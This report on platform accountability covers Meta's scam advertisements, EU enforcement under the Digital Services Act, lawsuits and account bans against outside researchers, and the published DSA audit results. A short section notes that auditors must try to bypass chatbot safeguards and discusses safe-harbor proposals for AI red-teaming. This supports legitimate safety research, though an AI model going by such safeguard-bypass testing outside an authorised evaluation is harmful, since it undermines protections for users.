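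Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had a clearer standard than Reset Tech's red flags, because it knows which firms it has authorised. It searched Meta's platforms for advertisements for currency trading and certain high-risk investments, and found 1,052 from unauthorised advertisers in one week of November 2025. Advertisers it had already reported to Meta placed 56 per cent of them. The count gives little indication of how common such advertisements are, because Meta did not supply the total, but it is good evidence that Meta did not stop known offenders.

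Auditors who rely on keywords can keep some of them in reserve. In the invented example, suppose they have a second list that finds a different 100 scams and that nobody has yet typed into the library. If Meta has removed only the scams that the first list finds, the second will still find 100, but if scams have become rarer across the platform, both counts will have fallen by a similar proportion. Because a search can now trigger deletions, auditors would need to save the results immediately and use a new list next time.

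### What outsiders, Meta and the Commission could each establish

Documents in Reuters' November 2025 investigation showed what Meta believed about the scale of the problem, which none of these tests could reveal. In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. They projected that scams and banned goods together would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Stone called the 10 per cent figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected one.

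The same documents described rules that auditors could not have found by searching the library. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. If they were less certain but still considered the advertiser a likely scammer, Meta charged it higher prices to discourage it. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

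A year later, the European Commission reached its own preliminary view in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December. The Commission drew on public evidence, Meta's answers to formal requests for information, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it. It also found that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, and that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk.

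| | Outside searches and tests | Meta's internal estimates | The Commission's preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 634,000 advertisements in three months in the Austrian study | 15 billion showings a day worldwide | Millions of advertisements and billions of impressions in the EU |
| What only this source could show | Specific advertisements that other people can check, and gaps in the library | What Meta believed, what it earned and how much revenue it would give up | How Meta's conduct measures up to its legal duties, in the view of the authority that can fine it |
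| Main weakness | No view of the whole platform, and Meta controls the library | Meta disputes the revenue estimate, and the public has the documents only because of a leak | Not final, and Meta has yet to respond in full |

Public data are not enough to reconcile the three figures. The Austrian researchers counted advertisements that matched mostly German phrases, Meta estimated how often people worldwide saw a scam, and the Commission did not state the period its totals covered. Still, the advertisements the Austrian researchers found reached EU accounts about a billion times in three months, while Meta's estimate implies well over a trillion showings worldwide in the same length of time. Even allowing for the difference in area covered, the keyword searches probably found only a small part of the problem.

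Outside evidence helped to build the Commission's case, but it is hard to say how much. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, asked the Commission in May 2026 to speed up its investigation. In *Sponsored by Scammers*, BEUC reported that its members had flagged 893 fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms, TikTok and Google, and that Meta rejected nearly 43 per cent of the reports it received. BEUC's complaint may have added to the evidence, but it did not prompt the proceedings against Meta, which the Commission had opened in April 2024.

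Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). That is a large enforcement effort, but the number doesn't measure how many scams got through.

Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether to confirm its view. If the Commission does confirm it, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 figures. In its announcement, the Commission does not accuse Meta of manipulating the Ad Library, but the measures it suggests include verifying advertisers, which Meta's staff had tried to avoid by cleaning up the Japanese searches.

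## Blocked accounts and lawsuits: the law on auditing without permission

Auditors could still search Meta's Ad Library after the company cleaned it up, but platforms have stopped other audits outright by closing researchers' accounts, threatening legal action or suing. US courts have made it much harder to treat this kind of research as hacking, but an auditor can still lose an account or face years of litigation over a website's terms of service.

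### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU), studied how political advertisers target people on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's Ad Library can't provide this information because it lists advertisements without showing who saw them.

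Facebook warned the team to stop using the extension or change how it collected data, and threatened "additional enforcement action", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. Mike Clark, a product director on Facebook's privacy team, said the extension evaded the company's detection systems and scraped usernames, advertisements and links to profiles, as quoted in Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

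Clark also said that Facebook had spent months trying to give three of the researchers the data they wanted in a way that protected privacy. Clark wrote that the company had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Edelman (2021) observed in *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up* that this made it seem as if the company had no choice.

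Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites the letter in a wider argument that platforms use the law against their critics.

Facebook could no longer use the FTC as an excuse for the ban, but this made little practical difference because a platform can close an account under its own terms without going to court. Laura Edelson, a doctoral researcher who helped run the project, said the ban also cut the team off from Ad Library data and from CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts (Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021)). The ban therefore affected research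 that did not need the disputed extension.

Facebook's offer of data would not have been a full substitute, because the researchers would have had to trust Facebook to supply complete records. In December 2019, days before a British general election, almost half of the British advertisements in Facebook's Ad Library disappeared. Facebook also once published a report that listed a page from an obscure site connected to former football players as the most viewed web page. The New York Times found that in an earlier version, the most viewed page was a news story about a death allegedly linked to a COVID-19 vaccine.

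### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study

A week after the NYU ban, AlgorithmWatch revealed that it had closed its own study of Instagram a month earlier. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers had installed a browser add-on that copied the posts in their feeds. AlgorithmWatch compared these and concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways. It also found that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both claims and called the methods flawed without listing the flaws.

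In May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. It told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Facebook's terms of service, which ban automated data collection, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson later told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had made no such threat and had wanted to find a way for the project to continue.

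AlgorithmWatch answered that its volunteers were only looking at their own feeds and choosing to share them. But it did not want to test that argument in court against a company worth a trillion dollars. On 13 July it ended the project and deleted the data, though its media partners kept anonymised copies.

Facebook and AlgorithmWatch disagree about what Facebook meant, and only AlgorithmWatch has published a detailed account of the meeting. A small organisation may give up after such a meeting even if the company never intends to sue.

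### How far the privacy argument holds

Facebook had good reason to be wary of researchers who collect data. In the mid-2010s, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz built by the academic Aleksandr Kogan. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had not installed the quiz. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

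Meta spokesperson Andy Stone cited that fine when defending the NYU ban and said research was no excuse for breaking privacy rules. The comparison is fair in one respect, since volunteers can agree to share their own data but not other people's. The privacy objection therefore depends on whose data the NYU extension collected besides the volunteers'.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is Eager to be the Arbiter of Truth About Itself*, the people who had not consented were advertisers. Their ads are public, and Facebook itself keeps them in an archive. This answers most of the objection about consent, because someone who pays to show strangers a political message has a much weaker claim to privacy than someone whose data was collected because a friend took a quiz.

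A fault or a later update could make any tool of this kind collect more than the researchers intended. That risk would justify inspecting the code and agreeing limits on what it may copy, but it does not explain why Facebook also had to cut off access to the Ad Library.

AlgorithmWatch's add-on is a harder case because volunteers' Instagram feeds contain photographs from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could confirm this in the published code. This makes a repeat of Cambridge Analytica very unlikely, but the data did leave the volunteers' browsers, and under the GDPR even a brief transfer is processing that needs a legal basis. Consent is only one possible basis, so the lack of it does not by itself make the transfer unlawful. AlgorithmWatch closed the project before a court could decide.

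### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X went further than Facebook and sued. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group with offices in the US and Britain, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. Charles Breyer, the federal judge who heard the case, describes how the group got its data in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024). (At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.)

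For a report called "Toxic Twitter", CCDH used a tool that works through X's search function to scrape posts from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated. It estimated that those accounts would earn X up to $19 million a year in advertising. For other publications it used Brandwatch, a service that licenses posts from X and sells tools to analyse them. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, which was, had lent CCDH its login.

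X claimed CCDH had breached X's terms of service by scraping, broken computer-misuse law by using Brandwatch, and interfered with Brandwatch's contract. It said CCDH had picked data selectively to frighten off advertisers, and that at least eight had immediately paused their spending. X asked for at least tens of millions of dollars.

CCDH replied that X was complaining about harm to its reputation but did not want to prove that the reports were false. X conceded at a hearing that it had alleged no damages it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts and told nobody. In March 2024, Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and dismissed all of it without letting X amend its complaint.

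The ruling is a clear win for auditors, but it did not establish that CCDH's figures were right or that its methods were good. Borrowing another organisation's login, if CCDH did that, carries more legal risk than most of the methods in the audits of Facebook and X described earlier.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. X sued in July 2023, so CCDH has spent more than three years defending itself in a case it has so far won.

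### When research counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. For a long time it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service made access unauthorised. If it did, an auditor who opened a fake account could have been committing a federal crime.

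Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on hiring sites to check whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. They accepted that this would break the sites' terms and asked a court to decide whether it would also be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that it would not.

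Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so enforcing them with prison sentences would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". A user breaks the law only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password that proves the user is the person entitled to the information. Researchers who log in to their own test accounts have not bypassed such a gate. Bates did not decide whether it would be legal to gain access with false or borrowed business documents, which Wilson had once used.

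A year later, the Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people who are allowed to see information do not break the CFAA by obtaining it for an improper purpose. EFF, a digital rights group, gives an example close to the Facebook audits: if a user can look at housing advertisements, collecting them to study bias is not hacking, even if the site's terms forbid it.

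*Van Buren* did not say exactly what counts as a closed gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter, in which a company orders someone to stop, might still close one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held that a firm broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving such a letter, even though users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The same court held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages anyone can see is not access without authorisation.

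The most recent ruling concerns a shopping assistant, but it matters for audits that rely on volunteers. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out, then sued. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the agent works:

1. The user asks it to do something on Amazon, such as find a product.
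2. The agent takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, sends the requests to Amazon.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon was unlikely to win. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, because the agent is the user's tool and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, in which the firm had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly. They also drew on an earlier ruling that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data already sent to the user's computer.

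The NYU extension similarly copied advertisements that Facebook had already sent to a volunteer's browser, so on this reasoning NYU did not access Facebook's computers. An auditor who borrows volunteers' passwords and logs in from a university server would be much closer to *Power Ventures*.

The ruling binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, and it concerned a preliminary injunction rather than a final judgment. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. Researchers who use AI agents to run sock-puppet accounts from their own machines therefore cannot assume the decision covers them.

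### What companies can sue for instead

Both *Sandvig* and the Perplexity ruling leave companies free to enforce their terms as contracts. hiQ won on the hacking question, but a lower court later found that its scraping and use of fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on both practices. hiQ sold analysis based on LinkedIn data, so a court might be more sympathetic to a university, but the contract argument would be the same.

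The CCDH case suggests a limit on what a platform can recover. X could not separate its losses from the effect of the reports, and a company seeking compensation for damaging criticism would normally have to sue for defamation, which is a harder claim to win in the United States. The company has to show that a statement was false and, if it is a public figure, that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It may also have to hand over internal records about whether the statement was true, which CCDH argued was partly why X had avoided a defamation claim.

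A company can sometimes sue in a different country. X is suing Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in Ireland over an article it calls defamatory. A federal judge in California ordered X to stop, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

Companies can also sue for interference with contract over how an auditor obtained data from someone else, as X did in its claims about Brandwatch. This is a particular risk for auditors who use a commercial data service through a partner's subscription. A site may also have a claim for interference with its property, known as trespass to chattels, if it can show that automated visits burdened its servers.

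Some US states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which punish people for speaking on public issues. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or from gathering information for it. The court then strikes out the claim unless the company suing shows a reasonable probability of winning. Breyer held that scraping posts for a report counts as newsgathering, even if the scraping was improper, so the law covered X's contract claims.

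California's law does not apply to federal claims, such as those under the CFAA, or in Irish courts. It also gives researchers no way to recover an account that a platform has closed.

The risks in the United States now look roughly like this:

| Method | Risk under the CFAA | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping pages anyone can see | Low, at least in the Ninth Circuit | Breach of contract if the auditor has agreed to the site's terms |
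| Volunteers' browser extensions | Low if they only copy what the browser has already received | Closed accounts, and privacy claims if they copy other people's data |
| Fake accounts | Probably low with the auditor's own test login; uncertain with false documents; higher with someone else's credentials | Breach of contract, as in the hiQ case |
| Scraping behind a login | Uncertain, especially after a cease-and-desist letter | Breach of contract and closed accounts |
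| Automated queries | Depends on whether the pages are public and whose login the auditor uses | Breach of contract, and claims that the queries burdened the site's servers |

### Testing AI models against their usage terms

Someone who audits a chatbot through an ordinary paid account has permission to use it, so the main legal problem is usually the developer's usage terms rather than hacking law. AI developers commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or to produce certain harmful material, but an auditor has to try both to find out whether the safeguards work. A developer that monitors its users may be unable to tell such a test from real misuse, and may suspend the auditor's account before the audit is finished.

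*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. To stop criminals from claiming this protection, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

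Many technology companies already make the first promise to people who look for security flaws, such as a way to steal users' data. Longpre and colleagues wanted it to also cover other harms, including bias and dangerous advice. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic research on model safety in 2024. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt.

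These commitments reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but they are voluntary, and the company usually decides what counts as good faith. They offer less protection against account suspensions, which are more likely than lawsuits. Evaluators invited by a developer can avoid suspension, but have to accept confidentiality terms in return.

A law would be more dependable. The Knight Institute has asked Congress to protect public-interest research that safeguards privacy, and the EU's Digital Services Act already gives some researchers a right to platform data. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in other fields, such as finance, health and the environment, and lists legal immunity and protection from retaliation among the privileges these systems can give auditors.

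### US visa restrictions

Since 2025, some researchers have also had to worry about the US government. In early December that year, the State Department told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked on disinformation, content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. It told them to consider refusing applicants who had taken part in what it called censorship of Americans.

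On 23 December the department barred five Europeans from the country. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act; Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of organised efforts to pressure American platforms into suppressing views they opposed.

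Ahmed, the CCDH leader, is British but a permanent resident of the United States, so the decision threatened him with deportation, not just a refused visit. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The emergency order applied only to Ahmed and did not decide whether the policy was lawful.

These measures apply to far more than adversarial audits, and several of the five are campaigners or officials rather than auditors. But they add a risk that careful study design cannremove, because it depends on the researcher's citizenship. Researchers can reduce other risks by deleting other people's data or staying on public pages.

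### Which audits go ahead

Only a few of these disputes reached a judge, and court records don't include the studies that researchers dropped or never started. In their brief, the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute cite a 2023 survey in which 167 academics and other researchers reported cancelling, pausing or changing more than 100 studies of X. Over half mentioned a fear that X would sue over their findings or data. The affected studies included some on child safety and on how people on X discuss rape.

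The survey relies on researchers' own explanations, and X had also made its data much harder to obtain, so lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The ACLU and the Knight Institute also represent researchers in such disputes. But AlgorithmWatch gave up without being sued, which makes the fear of lawsuits easy to believe.

A large newspaper or a university with its own lawyers can take legal risks that a small charity or a doctoral student on a visa cannot. Findings that might drive away advertisers are also riskier to publish than findings a company can ignore. So if a subject has few critical audits, the platform may have little to hide, or the people best placed to study the subject may have been unable to take the risk.

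The law also affects what kind of evidence auditors collect. In the United States, copying what volunteers see is now fairly safe, while running fake accounts is riskier. Data from volunteers rarely supports causal claims, so an auditor who follows cautious legal advice may have good evidence of a pattern but be unable to test what causes it.

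## The European Union's Digital Services Act: paid auditors, outside researchers and the Commission

Researchers in the United States often don't know whether they may study a platform until the company threatens them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a legal right to access platforms' data. It also makes the largest platforms assess their own risks and pay for a yearly audit, and it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, investigate and fine them. All this oversight applies to the same companies, so the findings of the companies, their auditors, outside researchers and the Commission can be compared.

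The strictest rules cover services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their listing in court, lost, and have appealed.

### The yearly cycle

Every year, each company on the list goes through the same steps:

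1. It assesses the "systemic risks" of its service under Article 34. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The company has to consider how its own design and algorithms contribute to them.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks under Article 35.
3. It hires an outside firm under Article 37 to audit its compliance with the DSA, and gives that firm access to the data and premises it needs.
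4. The auditor gives a conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Where the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes.
5. The company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it will not.
6. It sends the full reports to the Commission and publishes versions without the parts it considers confidential.

A company must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In 2024 TikTok launched a programme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened an investigation and TikTok withdrew the programme.

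Outsiders cannot always see what a company has removed from its published reports. Someone asked the Commission for the parts removed from X's risk assessment, and the Commission refused without checking the document for parts it could release. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, confirmed that this was maladministration, according to Agence Europe.

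### Who decides what counts as compliance

The DSA requires platforms to take effective measures against risks but does not specify how far a risk must be reduced. Auditors therefore need benchmarks to test against, and under the Commission's audit rules the audited company proposes them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect this work to fall to the company's compliance department, which also organises the audit. If the auditor thinks a benchmark needs improvement, the rules point to a conclusion of "positive with comments" rather than a negative one.

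Suppose a platform sets its own target of reviewing 90 per cent of hate-speech reports within 48 hours, and reviews 92 per cent in that time. The auditor can check the figure against the company's logs and give a positive conclusion. But this check does not cover whether 48 hours is fast enough to prevent harm, or how much hate speech goes unreported.

The independence rules forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. They also treat it as a possible conflict of interest if the auditor has sold the company consultancy or software related to the matters audited. But a sentence added to the final text says the rules should not exclude firms that audit the company's accounts. Terzis and colleagues consider this a clear invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They doubt that a firm hired for both audits would readily publish a negative report on Meta or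 Google.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics raised similar concerns while the Commission was still drafting the rules. They argued that the big consulting firms often lack expertise in human rights and answer mainly to their shareholders. They asked that auditors consider evidence from outside researchers and that approved researchers be allowed to see unredacted audit reports.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which were published in late 2024 (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Albert read all 19 and found that the auditors' checks on systemic risks were mostly procedural. They looked at whether the company had a documented process and whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure.

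For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of the three said that a particular feature should have had one. They would have needed their own view of what a "critical impact" is to say that.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports disclose the benchmarks the platforms defined for themselves. This lets outside critics dispute the benchmarks as well as the results.

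### The published opinions

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, but some were still unpublished on 1 December, so the 2025 round is the latest with complete totals. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports. KPMG is one of the main auditors, so it has an interest in presenting the system as a success, though anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

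Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. The live-streaming pornography site Stripchat received a positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. But 79 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 15 per cent were positive with comments and only 6 per cent were negative.

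Both sets of figures can be right because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 80 obligations and each independently has a 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a report with no negatives is 0.94⁸⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. In reality the negatives cluster in certain companies, but an overall "negative" is still a poor measure of how well a company complies.

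A "negative" conclusion on an individual obligation can mean anything from a fault that no longer exists to outright non-compliance. In the report that Google (2025) published on its Play app store, one category of negative conclusion covers problems that the company had already fixed or was fixing under an agreed plan.

KPMG reports a "steady improvement" from the year before, when 11 per cent of conclusions were negative. Some of that improvement may come from changes in the audits. The percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, four services were new to the 2025 round, and X had changed its auditor. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, while X went from several to none. These results probably do not mean that Wikipedia had become a greater danger to the public than X.

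The results for particular duties are more informative:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

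Auditors gave negative conclusions much more often on the duty to send notifications, which they can test by comparing dates and messages in the company's records, than on the duties that require a judgement about harm. This could mean that platforms are worse at sending notifications than at protecting children, or that auditors avoid judgements for which they have no agreed standard.

That may be changing for children's safety. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which say, for example, that asking users to state their age is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a standard that the audited company did not write. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that in the 2026 reports, most companies compare their measures with the guidelines.

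### Why auditors decline to conclude

Auditors often give no conclusion on an obligation because the Commission is already investigating the company over it. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, on the grounds that the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

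For this reason, auditors in the 2024 round gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled systemic risks. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows auditors to withhold an opinion on these grounds. An auditor can always lack some evidence, and auditors usually deal with this by stating what their conclusion is based on. If they also withhold an opinion while a company appeals, the public could go years without an audit of the duties that seem most in doubt.

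Auditors do not handle open investigations consistently. In 2025, X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although none of its individual conclusions was negative. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry's advice. In 2024 it was the only firm to give negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not produce that assessment. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this purely as a safety measure and not examining the risks that leaving the posts up could create.

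X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. The change was legal, and some EU rules on financial audits require companies to rotate auditors to prevent overly close relationships. But of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. A company does not need to influence an auditor's findings if it can replace a critical auditor with one that has publicly committed to saying less.

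BDO (2025) attached its contract with X, its test procedures and its sampling method to its report, so readers can compare them with what FTI did a year earlier.

### What paid auditors can see

The main argument for paid audits is that the auditors can see records that outsiders never see. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two of the system's sharpest critics, accept that paid auditors get privileged access to a company's internal systems, staff and data.

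In the 2025 reports, some auditors used that access to compare companies' published transparency reports with the internal data behind them, and found that the two did not match. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that people have often questioned whether platforms' published data are reliable and complete. An outsider can show that a published figure is implausible but can rarely determine the correct one.

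Other auditors found platforms that did not prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", the expert organisations whose reports of illegal content must be given priority under the DSA. Some platforms had no technical means of recognising those reports. Auditors also found that technical errors had caused a few advertisements to be shown to children. A trusted flagger might notice slow replies, and a researcher using a sock-puppet account set to age 15 might record an advertisement, but neither could tell whether the cause was a software fault or a policy.

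FTI's missing document is perhaps the best example. A researcher who finds nothing about data use in X's published risk assessment might assume that X left that information out as confidential. FTI could ask X for the document, and learned that X could not supply it.

The access is valuable, but auditors have mostly used it to check paperwork and processes. For example, no 2025 report gave a negative conclusion on the transparency of recommendation systems, though auditors remarked that many platforms still explain too little about how they weight different factors. Bekavac and Mayer, working from outside, had the same problem with X, whose 2025 code they found to contain no ranking weights. The auditors could have asked X for the weights and tested how they affected people's feeds.

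### Access to public data

Article 40 gives outside researchers two routes to data. The easier one covers data already public on the platform, such as posts and the number of people who liked them. Researchers don't have to work for a university to use it, but the European Commission (2025) says they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks.

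Platforms were closing their own research tools as this right took effect. X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but fewer people qualified to use it. When the Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, one concern was that the company was withdrawing CrowdTangle just before the European elections without an adequate substitute.

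In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached this part of the law. It said their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the EU's privacy law. Facebook had made a similar argument against AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study.

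Paid auditors were checking the same duty at the time, but in the 2025 round none gave a negative conclusion on researchers' access at any of the 23 services. KPMG attributes this partly to limited testing and partly to auditors' reluctance to reach a conclusion while the Commission was investigating. Yet testing this duty takes little inside knowledge. Testers only have to apply for the data, see how long it takes to arrive and compare the data they receive with what is on the site.

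### Access to non-public data

The harder route lets applicants request data that a platform does not publish, such as records of what the system recommended or the results of the company's own experiments. Auditors of X's feed lacked these records when they tried to connect its code with its effects.

To use this route, a researcher has to become a "vetted researcher". The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Communications Regulation Commission, Bulgaria's regulator. A typical application goes like this:

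1. The researcher applies through an EU website for specific data from a named platform.
2. The national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether the researcher and the project qualify.
3. If they do, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. A mediator may help to settle the dispute.
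5. The regulator continues to supervise the researcher and can end the access later.

Matheson, an Irish law firm, adds that regulators also have to consider privacy and copyright law, which helps to explain why decisions are slow.

Much of the work falls to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list. It surveyed researchers shortly before the route opened, and 103 of them planned to make a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the route opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, the European Commission reports.

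The gap does not prove that the procedure puts people off, because they often plan more than they do, but one early application suggests that it might. A team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how the procedure should work. They applied through the Dutch regulator, and on 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator replied that they had failed five of the seven conditions. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) says that they had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, that they were independent of commercial interests, or that they could keep the data secure.

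These are reasonable things to check before sharing people's private data, and a better-documented application might have passed. But these applicants had helped to test the procedure, and they still waited almost four months and failed most of the conditions. A small group with no legal staff will find it harder.

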